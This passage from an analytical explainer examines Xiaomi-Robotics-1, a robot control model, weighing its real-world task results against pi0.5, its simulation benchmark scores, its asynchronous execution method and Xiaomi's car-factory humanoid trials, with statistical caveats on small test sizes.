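| Get one end of the stack into the tray | 20 |
| Push the whole stack in | 30 |
| Return both arms to their resting position | 10 |

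A robot that gets one end of the paper into the tray and then jams scores 60%, even though the printer still can't be used. A robot that fills the tray but leaves an arm in the way scores 90%, and presumably the attempt still counts as a failure. In phone packing, picking up the manual earns 30 points and picking up the phone only 10, probably because a thin booklet is harder to grasp.

The progress score shows how much of the task the robot completed in failed attempts. With the smaller budget, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at loading laundry, and its average progress was 96%. It therefore lost 40 of 1,000 possible points across the ten attempts. Each of the job's five steps is worth 20 points, so the robot must have missed one step in each of the two failed attempts.

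### The results

The main comparison is with π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that Xiaomi fine-tuned on the same jobs. The *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page gives these success rates:

| Job | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
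| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi also tested its previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had a lower average than the new model with both amounts of data. With 36 hours of data it never finished loading the laundry, and it refilled the printer in at most 2 of 10 attempts. With 144 hours it packed the box every time, as the other two models did.

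With the smaller set of demonstrations, average progress was 90% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 66% for π0.5. Excluding successful attempts, which score 100%, the averages were about 60% and 43%. So π0.5 failed more often and also tended to get less done when it failed. In the laundry task, it had trouble opening the machine, which left it little chance to show whether it could do the later steps.

The gap between the two models on the laundry job could come from a fairly modest difference at each step, because the chance of failure builds up over a long job. If the five steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a robot with a 96% chance of completing each step would finish about 80% of its attempts, while one with an 83% chance would finish about 40%.

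The report stresses that the rooms in the out-of-the-box tests were new, but it doesn't say this about the rooms in this experiment. The robot may well have worked where people recorded the demonstrations. That would help explain why the same model averaged only 11.1% in Xiaomi's December tests, which took place in locations the demonstrations didn't cover. The December tests also used different tasks, but a team that records nine hours of demonstrations in one room probably shouldn't expect 75% in another.

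### What ten attempts can show

A robot that refills the printer in 7 of 10 attempts might succeed much more or less often than 70% in the long run. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. One common method is Wilson's. If $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z=1.96$, the interval is

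$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 7 successes in 10, the centre of the interval is 64% and it extends 25 points either way.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, printer, 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| π0.5, printer, 36 hours | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, all jobs, 36 hours | 30 of 40 | 60–86% |
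| π0.5, all jobs, 36 hours | 16 of 40 | 26–55% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, all jobs, 144 hours | 34 of 40 | 71–93% |
| π0.5, all jobs, 144 hours | 21 of 40 | 37–67% |

Even the printer result, which shows the widest gap with 36 hours of data, isn't conclusive on its own. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two about 7% of the time. For box packing with little data, the results differ by a single attempt.

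Pooling the four jobs gives much firmer evidence. If the models were equally good, a gap as wide as 30 against 16 out of 40 would occur well under 1% of the time. But the pooled interval applies only to more attempts at these four jobs in the same conditions, and doesn't cover the uncertainty about whether Xiaomi would have found a similar gap with four other jobs.

Xiaomi also calls its model more data-efficient. The most direct support is that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had 30 successes with 36 hours of demonstrations, while π0.5 had 21 with 144 hours. Chance would produce a gap like this about 6% of the time, so it is decent evidence, but weaker than the comparison in which both models had the same amount of data. Quadrupling the data helped both models about equally, adding four successes for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and five for π0.5.

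Printer refilling is the odd result, because Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate fell from 70% to 60% with four times the data, a difference of one attempt out of ten. Even if the extra demonstrations had raised its true success rate from 70% to 80%, ten attempts with each amount of data would still produce a drop about one time in five. π0.5 didn't improve at this job either, which is slightly more interesting. Perhaps handling paper takes something other than more demonstrations of the same kind, but testing this would require far more attempts.

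### Moving while the next chunk is computed

Xiaomi fine-tuned both of its own models for asynchronous execution, the method from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* that keeps the robot moving while the network computes the next action chunk. With this method, successive chunks may conflict. For example, the robot might be carrying a stack of paper toward the tray from the left when a new chunk, generated from fresh noise, starts an approach from the right. Switching between them would jerk the arm, which could bend the paper and put the robot in a position unlike any in its training data, where its next predictions would probably be worse.

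To prevent this, the program gives the network the movements the robot is already going to make. Suppose a chunk has 30 movements, a thirtieth of a second apart, and the robot requests a new chunk after movement 20. The computation takes 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 movements, so movements 21, 22 and 23 have to come from the old chunk. The program supplies movements 21 to 24 from the old chunk as the fixed beginning, or prefix, of the new one. The robot switches to the new chunk at movement 24, which is the same in both, and movement 25 is the first new one.

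If $\Delta t_c$ is the length of the prefix and $\Delta t_{\text{inf}}$ is the computing delay, both counted in movements, the method requires

$$\Delta t_c\ge\Delta t_{\text{inf}}.$$

With a shorter prefix, the robot would still be carrying out old movements at moments for which the network had already planned something else.

Training only on pure noise would not prepare the network for such prefixes, so Xiaomi includes them in training. For each example, the software chooses a number from 0 to 6 and puts that many noise-free recorded movements before the noisy ones. Six movements last 200 milliseconds. The same network can therefore handle a range of delays, which is useful if the new model is slower than the old one.

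A DiT that simply copied the prefix would keep pushing if a sheet caught on the edge of the tray. To prevent this, Xiaomi uses the mask that hides the prefix from the later part of the chunk, shifts the position numbers of the noisy movements by 10 so that the network can distinguish them from the fixed ones, and gives more weight to training examples where the network's predictions are far off. The *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* project page also describes hiding random parts of the prefix while always leaving its last few movements visible.

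### Is the comparison with π0.5 fair?

Black, Brown and colleagues at Physical Intelligence presented π0.5 in April 2025. Like Xiaomi-Robotics-1, it was meant to work in homes it had not seen. π0.5 first writes a short command for the next step, such as picking up a mitten, and an action network then generates the movements. It learned from images and text as well as recordings from mobile and fixed robots.

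Xiaomi followed the official fine-tuning procedure in OpenPi, Physical Intelligence's public code, and started from the base version of π0.5. That is a reasonable way to treat a competitor's model, but Xiaomi's own model had a different recipe and a different starting point:

| | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Post-trained model | Base model | Pre-trained model |
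| Fine-tuning | Asynchronous | OpenPi procedure | Asynchronous |

The asynchronous recipe probably doesn't explain the 35-point gap. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 used it too, and still failed every attempt at the laundry task with the smaller set of demonstrations. Smooth motion mainly makes a robot faster, and a slow robot can still refill a printer unless the time limit is strict.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already trained on thousands of hours of data from Xiaomi's own two-armed and wheeled robots before fine-tuning. If Xiaomi used the same kinds of robot for this experiment, as seems likely, its model had already learned to work with their cameras, reach and speed, while π0.5 had to learn this from the demonstrations along with the four tasks. Some of π0.5's failures may have come from unfamiliarity with the robot rather than a general weakness.

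Xiaomi attributes the advantage to large-scale pre-training and careful post-training. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, and neither can the comparison with Xiaomi-Robotics-0, because the new model has both more handheld data and more robot data. Xiaomi already had 5B models with and without handheld pre-training from the out-of-the-box tests. Fine-tuning both on the same 36 hours would have answered much of the question by showing how much the handheld recordings help with a new job. The out-of-the-box tests remain the better evidence for handheld pre-training, since they held the robot data fixed.

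The comparison supports the claim that a team with Xiaomi's robots and 36 hours of demonstrations for these jobs would do better to start from Xiaomi-Robotics-1 than from π0.5. The advantage could be much smaller for a team with other robots.

π0.5 was also no longer Physical Intelligence's latest model. The company had followed it in November 2025 with $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, which learns from a robot's own experience as well as from demonstrations. In April 2026 came π0.7, which accepts more detailed prompts, including generated pictures of what the scene should look like after the next step. Xiaomi cites both models but compares its own with neither, so the 40% in its results belongs to a model that was fifteen months old.

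π0.7 has its own problem with the word "new". The Decoder recounts that Physical Intelligence drew criticism for claiming that the model could generalise, when it may have been recalling similar examples from its training data. The same doubt applies to Xiaomi's four jobs until someone searches the 100,000 hours for washing machines and printers.

### Ten minutes with a suitcase

Xiaomi's longest demonstration in July was a video of a robot moving around a room to pack a suitcase, which takes over ten minutes. Xiaomi says the footage is uncut and the robot worked autonomously. At 30 movements a second, the rate used for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the robot would make 18,000 movements in ten minutes. Small errors can add up over that many movements, so finishing even once is an achievement.

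The report gives no success rate, progress score or number of attempts for the suitcase task. An uncut video rules out edits within the attempt, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before it. If the robot succeeded only 20% of the time, a team that filmed ten attempts would have an 89% chance of getting at least one successful attempt on video. Xiaomi also doesn't say whether the model had extra training for this task, though its post-training data does include bag packing, which is related.

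A longer demonstration followed in November. A system built on the pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 worked for more than 30 minutes in a company apartment building, covering three rooms and over 50 tasks, according to *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the robot sweeping the floor, clearing used tissues and cups from tables and straightening sofa cushions. Before leaving, it looked around for anything it had missed.

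Xiaomi put this system through several more rounds of post-training than the July model and added an agent, a program that plans the work and decides what to do next. The agent could matter a great deal over 50 tasks. If each task succeeded 95% of the time and the robot never retried a failed task, it would complete all 50 in only 8% of runs. At 99% per task, the figure would be about 60%. An agent that checks the room and retries failed tasks could raise those odds even if the robot's individual movements were no better. Neither account gives the number of runs or the share of tasks that the robot completed correctly.

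## Results on four simulation benchmarks

Ten attempts per job is a small test, and simulation is the usual way to run more. Software can repeat a task thousands of times without anyone having to take the paper back out of the printer, and every model can face the same starting arrangements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports results on four simulation benchmarks, and on each of them the model beat the best earlier success rate that Xiaomi lists:

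| Benchmark | Best earlier model | Its success rate | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | World2Act | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| RoboCasa365 | ABot-M0.6 | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| VLABench | ERVLA | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| RoboDojo | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.80% | 13.93% |

All of these results come after training on demonstrations from the simulator, which a model needs because a simulated robot has its own arms, cameras and graphics. The benchmarks vary a lot in how much their tests differ from those demonstrations.

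### RoboCasa: 24 kitchen jobs

*RoboCasa* (2024) describes a simulator with 120 kitchens and over 2,500 objects. In the standard test, a one-armed robot does 24 short tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on a tap or pressing a button on an appliance. Xiaomi trained its model on the benchmark's official set of 300 software-generated demonstrations. This probably means 300 per task, since 300 in total would leave about a dozen for each.

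The test uses the same tasks as training but new objects of the same kinds, and two of the five test kitchens have styles that are not in the training data. Xiaomi ran 100 attempts at each task, 2,400 in all.

The gain of 1.9 points is small even for a test of that size. If two equally good models each made 2,400 attempts, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven. The test also has no official leaderboard, according to GINIGEN-AI's *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard*, so the earlier figures come from each team's own runs. Xiaomi's model can fairly be ranked among the best on this test, but the result adds little evidence that it generalises.

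### RoboCasa365: new combinations of steps

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany et al., 2026) extends the simulator to 365 tasks, 220 of which require the robot to drive as well as handle objects. It combines the floor plans of 50 American homes, copied from property listings, with 50 styles of fittings and surfaces to make 2,500 kitchens. People steered the simulated robot through 300 of the tasks, 100 times each. Xiaomi trained on this official dataset of about 400 hours.

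The test has 50 tasks in three groups. Atomic-Seen contains 18 single-step tasks, such as closing the fridge. Composite-Seen and Composite-Unseen each contain 16 tasks with several steps. The training data includes demonstrations of all the Composite-Seen tasks but none of the Composite-Unseen tasks.

| Model | Atomic-Seen | Composite-Seen | Composite-Unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 16.9% |
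| Qwen-RobotManip | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% | 35.9% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 46.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% | 57.4% |

Xiaomi's model matches ABot-M0.6 on single steps. On unseen combinations, it succeeds four times as often as ABot-M0.6 and about twice as often as Qwen-RobotManip, which had the previous best result in that group. When each group is weighted by its number of tasks, unseen combinations contribute 7.7 points of the 10.8-point lead over ABot-M0.6, seen combinations 2.8 and single steps 0.3.

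The same weighting settles a small discrepancy. Xiaomi's report gives the average as 57.4% in its abstract and results but 57.6% in its introduction. The three groups give

$$\frac{18\times 80.2+16\times 57.1+16\times 32.1}{50}=57.4,$$

so 57.6% is presumably a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft.

#### Why the unseen combinations matter most

A model can do well on the first two groups by reproducing what people did in 100 demonstrations of the same task. This still takes skill because the objects move around, but the order of the steps is always in the data. For an unseen task, the model must infer the steps and their order from the instruction.

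The unseen tasks vary considerably in how much they differ from the training tasks. To reheat a waffle, for example, the robot has to open the microwave, put in a bowl with the waffle, close the door and turn the microwave on. The training data includes opening, loading, closing and starting microwaves, as well as a task in which the robot steams food in one, so the individual movements and part of the sequence are familiar. Another unseen task requires tipping vegetables out of a pan onto a plate, a movement that Nasiriany and colleagues describe as having little overlap with the rest of the benchmark.

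The unseen tasks don't seem to be inherently harder. They average 3.8 steps, the same as the seen combinations. Nasiriany and colleagues also trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model on 500 demonstrations of every task in both groups, without any earlier training on the benchmark, and it succeeded 35.0% of the time on Composite-Seen and 33.3% on Composite-Unseen. Most of the drop in Xiaomi's model, from 57.1% to 32.1%, therefore probably comes from having no demonstrations of the unseen tasks. ABot-M0.6 falls much further, from 48.3% to 7.9%.

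Official entries run in the same set of 2,500 kitchens that the training data comes from, according to *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), so the benchmark is a weaker test of robustness to unseen scenes than Xiaomi's description suggests. Some novelty remains because 100 demonstrations of a task can cover at most 100 of those kitchens. The robot will usually do the task in a kitchen where the data shows only other tasks or that the data doesn't show at all.

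*Body and Soul* (2026) reports a later rerun that supports Xiaomi's numbers. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 115 of 200 test scenes (57.5%) and in 21 of 64 scenes with unseen combinations (32.8%).

### VLABench: new objects, surfaces and wording

VLABench tests whether a robot can follow requests that need some interpretation. The benchmark has 100 task categories, but Xiaomi followed the standard procedure and trained on ten tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each. It tested the model on five tracks. The In-distribution track resembles the training data. The others introduce unfamiliar objects (Cross-Category), requests that need everyday knowledge (Commonsense), requests that only imply what the person wants (Instruction), and changes to surfaces and backgrounds (Texture). The model made 50 attempts per task on each track, 2,500 in total.

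Besides the success rate, VLABench has a progress score and an intention score, which measures how well the robot understood the request. ERVLA, the best earlier model, does better than Xiaomi's on some of these measures:

| Track | Success, ERVLA | Success, Xiaomi | Intention, ERVLA | Intention, Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 69.7% | 75.6% | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| Cross-Category | 47.0% | 53.0% | 66.4 | 66.4 |
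| Commonsense | 44.0% | 48.4% | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| Instruction | 58.0% | 55.8% | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Texture | 47.4% | 62.6% | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Average | 53.2% | 59.1% | 70.4 | 69.9 |

Xiaomi's model does worse than ERVLA on all three measures in the Instruction track, and its average intention score is half a point lower. With 500 attempts per model, the 2.2-point gap in success on the Instruction track could easily be due to chance. The model's 15.2-point lead on the Texture track is unlikely to be due to chance, and it accounts for about half of the model's overall advantage.

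Xiaomi-Robotics-1's advantage over ERVLA seems to lie mostly in carrying out movements and coping with a changed appearance. It doesn't seem to understand requests any better. On the Cross-Category track the two models have the same intention score, but Xiaomi-Robotics-1 finishes the task more often. On the In-distribution track it has a lower intention score than ERVLA and still finishes more often.

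#### Training on written reasoning

For this benchmark Xiaomi added chain-of-thought training, in which the VLM learns to write out intermediate reasoning. If someone says they are thirsty, for instance, such text might state that the person wants a drink and that the bottle is on the left. Xiaomi applied this extra loss with a probability of 50%, alongside the usual loss for movements:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+b\,L_{\text{CoT}},\qquad P(b=1)=P(b=0)=0.5.$$

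Here $L_{\text{CoT}}$ is the error in predicting the words of the reasoning, and $b$ switches it on or off.

The VLABench result therefore doesn't come only from the recipe Xiaomi used for its household robots. Xiaomi gives no score without the added training, so the effect of that training is unknown. The training can't easily explain the lead over ERVLA, because Xiaomi took the method from ERVLA, and several researchers worked on both models. It could explain part of the 11-point lead over π0.5, which scored 48.1%.

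### RoboDojo: five kinds of difficulty

RoboDojo is much harder than the other three. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups that they call dimensions:

- Generalization: the same tasks with and without new objects, lighting, backgrounds and up to 25 pieces of clutter.
- Precision: tasks with little room for error, such as pushing tubes into narrow holes.
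- Long-Horizon: tasks with many dependent steps, such as sorting objects that one arm may have to pass to the other.
- Memory: tasks that depend on something no longer in view.
- Open: requests that the training data doesn't contain, though it does contain the skills they need.

The official training set has 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, plus 100 simple pick-and-place recordings with varied backgrounds, for a total of 20.7 hours. It contains nothing for the eight Open tasks. A model attempts each task 50 times. RoboDojo averages the five dimensions equally so that the larger ones don't dominate.

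The table below compares Xiaomi's success rates with the best earlier rate in each dimension. The last column gives the results of three experts who controlled the simulated robot in virtual reality. Each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped build the training set.

| Dimension | Best earlier model | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 9.33% (Spatial Forcing) | 17.00% | 87.83% |
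| Precision | 12.00% (X-VLA) | 18.83% | 64.00% |
| Long-Horizon | 14.92% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 23.67% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 12.11% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 6.56% | 74.33% |
| Open | 1.67% (π0.5) | 3.58% | 79.75% |
| Average | 8.80% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 13.93% | 76.03% |

RoboDojo also gives a score out of 100 with partial credit for completed steps. Xiaomi's model averages 20.07, compared with 13.07 for Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and 80.42 for the human experts. The gap between score and success rate is widest on Long-Horizon tasks, where the model often completes some steps and then fails. It scores 38.39 on these tasks but finishes only 23.67% of its attempts.

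#### Memory and open requests

In one Memory task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA has a built-in way to use earlier images. Xiaomi gave its model only current images, so the model has no record of the object that went past. It can still succeed by guessing, or if the current scene shows which object is correct.

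A model without memory comes second, which is a little surprising. EventVLA, which has a dedicated memory, succeeded 4.78% of the time. Chen and colleagues watched recordings of the tests and found that many failures on these tasks came from clumsy handling or performing the wrong step, even when the model had the necessary clue. Better movements can therefore raise the success rate on tasks that don't depend too heavily on memory.

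The Open result is the lowest of the five. The percentages are consistent with three rounds of 50 attempts at each of the eight tasks, which would mean 43 successes in 1,200 attempts for Xiaomi's model and 20 for π0.5. The improvement is probably real, but Xiaomi's model still fails about 27 times for every success. People steering the same robot succeed in four out of five attempts, so the tasks are possible.

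The model scores higher, at 32.1%, on RoboCasa365's unseen combinations, although that test also requires familiar skills in an unfamiliar task. One likely reason is that RoboCasa365 supplies 300 training tasks to recombine, while RoboDojo supplies 34. RoboDojo's tasks also appear to be harder in general, because the model scores below 24% even in the dimensions with demonstrations.

The Generalization figure also combines attempts in standard and randomised scenes, half in each, and Xiaomi doesn't give separate rates. In Chen and colleagues' tests, nearly every model scored at least two thirds lower in randomised scenes than in standard ones. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA fell from 21.98 to 1.57 and Xiaomi's previous model from 13.81 to 1.05. If the new model's 17% comes mostly from standard scenes, it is weak evidence of how the model performs in randomised ones.

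### A 58% gain and a 14% success rate

The *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page lists a relative gain of 58.3% for RoboDojo, the largest of the four. The arithmetic is correct:

$$13.93-8.80=5.13\text{ points},\qquad \frac{5.13}{8.80}=58.3\%.$$

The robot succeeds in about 14 of 100 attempts instead of 9. That is a large relative increase, but the robot still fails about 86 times, down from 91. Relative gains tend to look impressive when the starting rate is low. For example, π0.5 would have doubled its Open result with 40 successes in 1,200 attempts instead of 20.

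Counting failures instead of successes moves RoboDojo from first place to last:

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Relative gain in successes | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 1.9 | 2.6% | 7% |
| RoboCasa365 | 10.8 | 23.2% | 20% |
| VLABench | 5.9 | 11.1% | 13% |
| RoboDojo | 5.1 | 58.3% | 6% |

The relative gain is useful for comparing models on a hard test, where a few points can reflect a lot of progress. Someone who wants a robot to finish the job cares more about the failures that remain. For that purpose, RoboCasa365 is the strongest of the four results. On RoboDojo, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 closed about 8% of the gap between the best earlier model and the human experts.

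Success in simulation may not carry over to real robots. RoboDojo also has 18 tasks on real two-armed robots. π0.5, which ranked third in simulation by average score, came first of ten models on these tasks, with a success rate of 12.8%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded 3.9% of the time, and human operators succeeded every time. Xiaomi reports its new model's results on the simulated part of RoboDojo but not on the real-robot part.

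### How much comes from pre-training

Xiaomi presents the benchmark results as a sign that the benefits of scaling carry over to simulation. The results are consistent with that, but they cannot isolate the effect of the handheld recordings because the simulated tests, unlike the household ones, did not include a version of the model without handheld pre-training.

Some of the 32.1% that Xiaomi's model reached on RoboCasa365 must come from the breadth of the benchmark's own simulated demonstrations. Nasiriany and colleagues first trained GR00T N1.5 on human demonstrations of either 50 or 300 of the benchmark's tasks, then on 50 demonstrations of each test task. Success on the Composite-Unseen tasks was 23.8% when the first stage covered 50 tasks and 32.3% when it covered 300. The model had trained on the Composite-Unseen tasks by then, so they were no longer unseen, but the experiment shows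 that training on a wide range of simulated tasks helps a model learn others.

But that data can't explain why Xiaomi's model beats others that trained on it. After training on the same 30,000 demonstrations, π0.5 averaged 16.9%, GR00T N1.5 averaged 20.0%, and an older method called Diffusion Policy averaged 6.1%. Possible reasons for Xiaomi's much higher score include the handheld recordings, the 7,200 hours of real-robot data, the network design, and the amount of computing used to train on the benchmark.

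Nasiriany and colleagues trained π0.5 for 48 hours on one graphics processor, with the largest batch of examples that would fit, and they warn that such choices can affect the ranking. They also trained GR00T N1.5 with a less computationally demanding method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and its average fell from 20.0% to 1.2%. If the training method alone can make that much difference, the 40-point gap between π0.5 and Xiaomi's model doesn't measure how much pre-training helps.

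RoboDojo has a similar problem. Xiaomi's previous model succeeded 4.18% of the time there and the new one 13.93%, but different teams prepared the two models for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues trained the previous model as one of 30, while Xiaomi had only its own model to prepare and knew it better.

The individual results are more informative than the averages. On RoboCasa365, ABot-M0.6 matches Xiaomi's model on single steps, so it evidently learned the benchmark's basic movements just as well, but it does far worse on combinations of steps that had no demonstrations. Experience with a wide range of tasks might explain that difference, whereas more training on the benchmark would not obviously do so. The Xiaomi model's lead on VLABench's Texture track fits this explanation, since the handheld recordings come from many different places. These results suggest that varied training data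 helped, but they don't show whether the benefit came from the handheld recordings or from the robot data, which also covers many homes.

### The leaderboards since July

The project page shows the RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo leaderboards as of 15 July 2026 and claims the best result on both for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Other models have since overtaken it on RoboCasa365. *Axiom-0* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 3 October, with a model called Paimon-0 first at 58.1%, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 second at 57.4% and Phasor-m7 third at 56.8%. By November, *Body and Soul* was citing a leaderboard result of 62.6% for a model called minionx.

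Paimon-0's 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that RoboCasa's maintainer ran 30 attempts per task when checking another entry, and two equally good models would often differ by 0.7 points in a test of that size. Paimon-0's 36.7% on the unseen combinations is more interesting, because it does slightly worse than Xiaomi's model in the other two groups. Minionx's 5.2-point lead would be hard to explain by chance.

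Other teams report higher numbers from their own tests. Axiom-0 succeeded in 1,558 of 2,500 attempts, or 62.3%. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 62.6%, but its model also trained on demonstrations of the 50 test tasks, including those meant to be unseen, so its figure shouldn't be ranked with the others.

RoboDojo's leaderboard also changes continuously, so a first place from July may not hold in December. Its rules for a verified entry are stricter than most. Developers must report three training runs, pass a check on hidden arrangements of objects, and publish the code and weights. Xiaomi had not yet published its weights in July, so its result presumably couldn't count as verified then.

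The largest improvements on RoboCasa365 have come from adding a second system on top of a robot model. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 77.0% overall and 71.3% on the unseen combinations for a system that keeps learning while the robot model inside it stays fixed. In *Body and Soul*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1 itself, and successes in the same 200 scenes rose from 115 to 141. Half of the net gain came from the unseen combinations, where successes rose from 21 to 34 out of 64. So in many of the scenes where Xiaomi's model had failed alone, it could make the necessary movements when another model helped direct it.

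## The 98% success rate in Xiaomi's car factory

In the week that Xiaomi published its model, some news sites claimed in headlines that a Xiaomi robot works almost as well as a person, as Clubic did in *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026). The claim comes from a separate announcement about humanoid robots in Xiaomi's car factory, made on 14 July 2026, two days before the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* report. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, wrote that the robots' success rate at loading nuts had risen from 90.2% to 98% in four months, as 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”*. Workers reach 99%, according to 钟 (2026) in *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」*. The robots also had two newer jobs, sorting flexible panels and folding crates, and succeeded 90% of the time at each.

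### Loading nuts

Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly* describes the first job, which is in the die-casting workshop. The robot picks up self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread when tightened, and fits them onto positioning pins on both sides of the workstation. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) gives two reasons why this is hard. The nut has ridges inside and sits at a different angle in the robot's hand after every grasp, so the robot has to correct the angle before the nut will fit. The pin also pulls on the nut magnetically.

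For the March test, Xiaomi combined its earlier VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with TacRefineNet, a network that uses touch to correct the robot's hold on an object. The robot used cameras in its head and at its wrists, touch sensors in its fingertips and readings from its joints. Touch helps because the fingers can hide the nut from the cameras when its angle matters most.

Xiaomi also used reinforcement learning. A DiT proposes movements, and a second network, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out. Training starts from recorded data and continues with the robot's own attempts, which reduces the need for teleoperation and lets the robot learn from failures that no human demonstrator would produce.

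A humanoid also has to keep its balance while it works. One of Xiaomi's two balance controllers takes under a millisecond to solve an optimisation problem with four strictly ranked levels of goals. It pursues lower-level goals only in ways that don't compromise the higher ones. If balance ranks above reaching, for instance, the robot leans towards a nut only as far as it can without falling. The other controller learned in simulation to recover from hard shoves.

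### Sorting panels and folding crates

The side panels of a car's centre console are large, irregular and soft. At the sorting station, the robot has to take a specific panel from a bin and put it in its assigned slot in a rack behind the robot. The factory's computer system supplies the panel and slot numbers, so the robot doesn't have to read a paper list, as 辛 (2026) explains in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*.

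The bin holds three rows of panels. To reach the far row, the robot bends forward and steadies itself with a hand on the bin's edge. Once it has a panel, it adjusts its grip with both hands, because a small error in how it holds a large part becomes a larger one at the part's far end. It then turns to the rack and pushes the panel into the slot.

Soft panels often catch on the way in. IT之家 (2026), in *小米机器人工厂实习新进展*, describes how the robot senses the force at the end of its arm and uses compliant control to free the panel. In the textbook version of compliant control, the hand behaves like a spring:

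$$F=K(x_{\text{target}}-x),$$

where $F$ is the force it applies, $x$ is its position and $K$ is its stiffness. Suppose a panel snags 2 cm short of its target. A stiff hand with $K=5{,}000$ newtons per metre would push with 100 newtons and might bend or break the panel. With $K=500$, it would push with only 10 newtons, which leaves time to change the angle and try again. Xiaomi's robot makes such small adjustments when it feels resistance, instead of repeating a fixed movement.

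The crate job calls for finer finger work. One robot places an empty crate in front of another, which hooks a fingertip under a pull ring, opens it and folds the sides down with both arms. The robot can't reach the second side to fold it from where it stands, so it first turns the crate until the latch faces it. Robots then push the stacked crates to their destination. The robots must keep pace with each other throughout and can share their progress through the factory system.

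Staff can take over a robot remotely if a failure might be dangerous or impossible to undo. This is sensible in a factory with people and expensive cars, but it makes the success rates harder to interpret.

### Which model ran the robot

Xiaomi's March statement names Xiaomi-Robotics-0. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reports that Lei also named it when he announced the trials. For the July announcement, neither the report of Lei's post nor TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) mentions a model. Clubic credits the improvement to combined vision and touch and to reinforcement learning, which were also the main parts of the approach in March. In August, eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) still named Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as an example of the models behind the humanoid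 and listed Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as a separate development.

It is doubtful, though possible, that Xiaomi was using an early version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in the factory before it published the report. The report contains no factory test, and its robots are wheeled manipulators and two-armed machines, not humanoids on legs. Its handheld recordings contain no touch or force data, which the factory jobs depend on. IT之家 and Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) both report that when Xiaomi presented new factory and household results together in November, it named Xiaomi-Robotics-1 only for the household ones. If its newest model had also been running the production line, Xiaomi would have had good reason to mention it.

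The system that reached 98% in July was most likely a descendant of the March system. That work and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 may well share code, staff and some data, but there is no published evidence that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has ever been used to load nuts.

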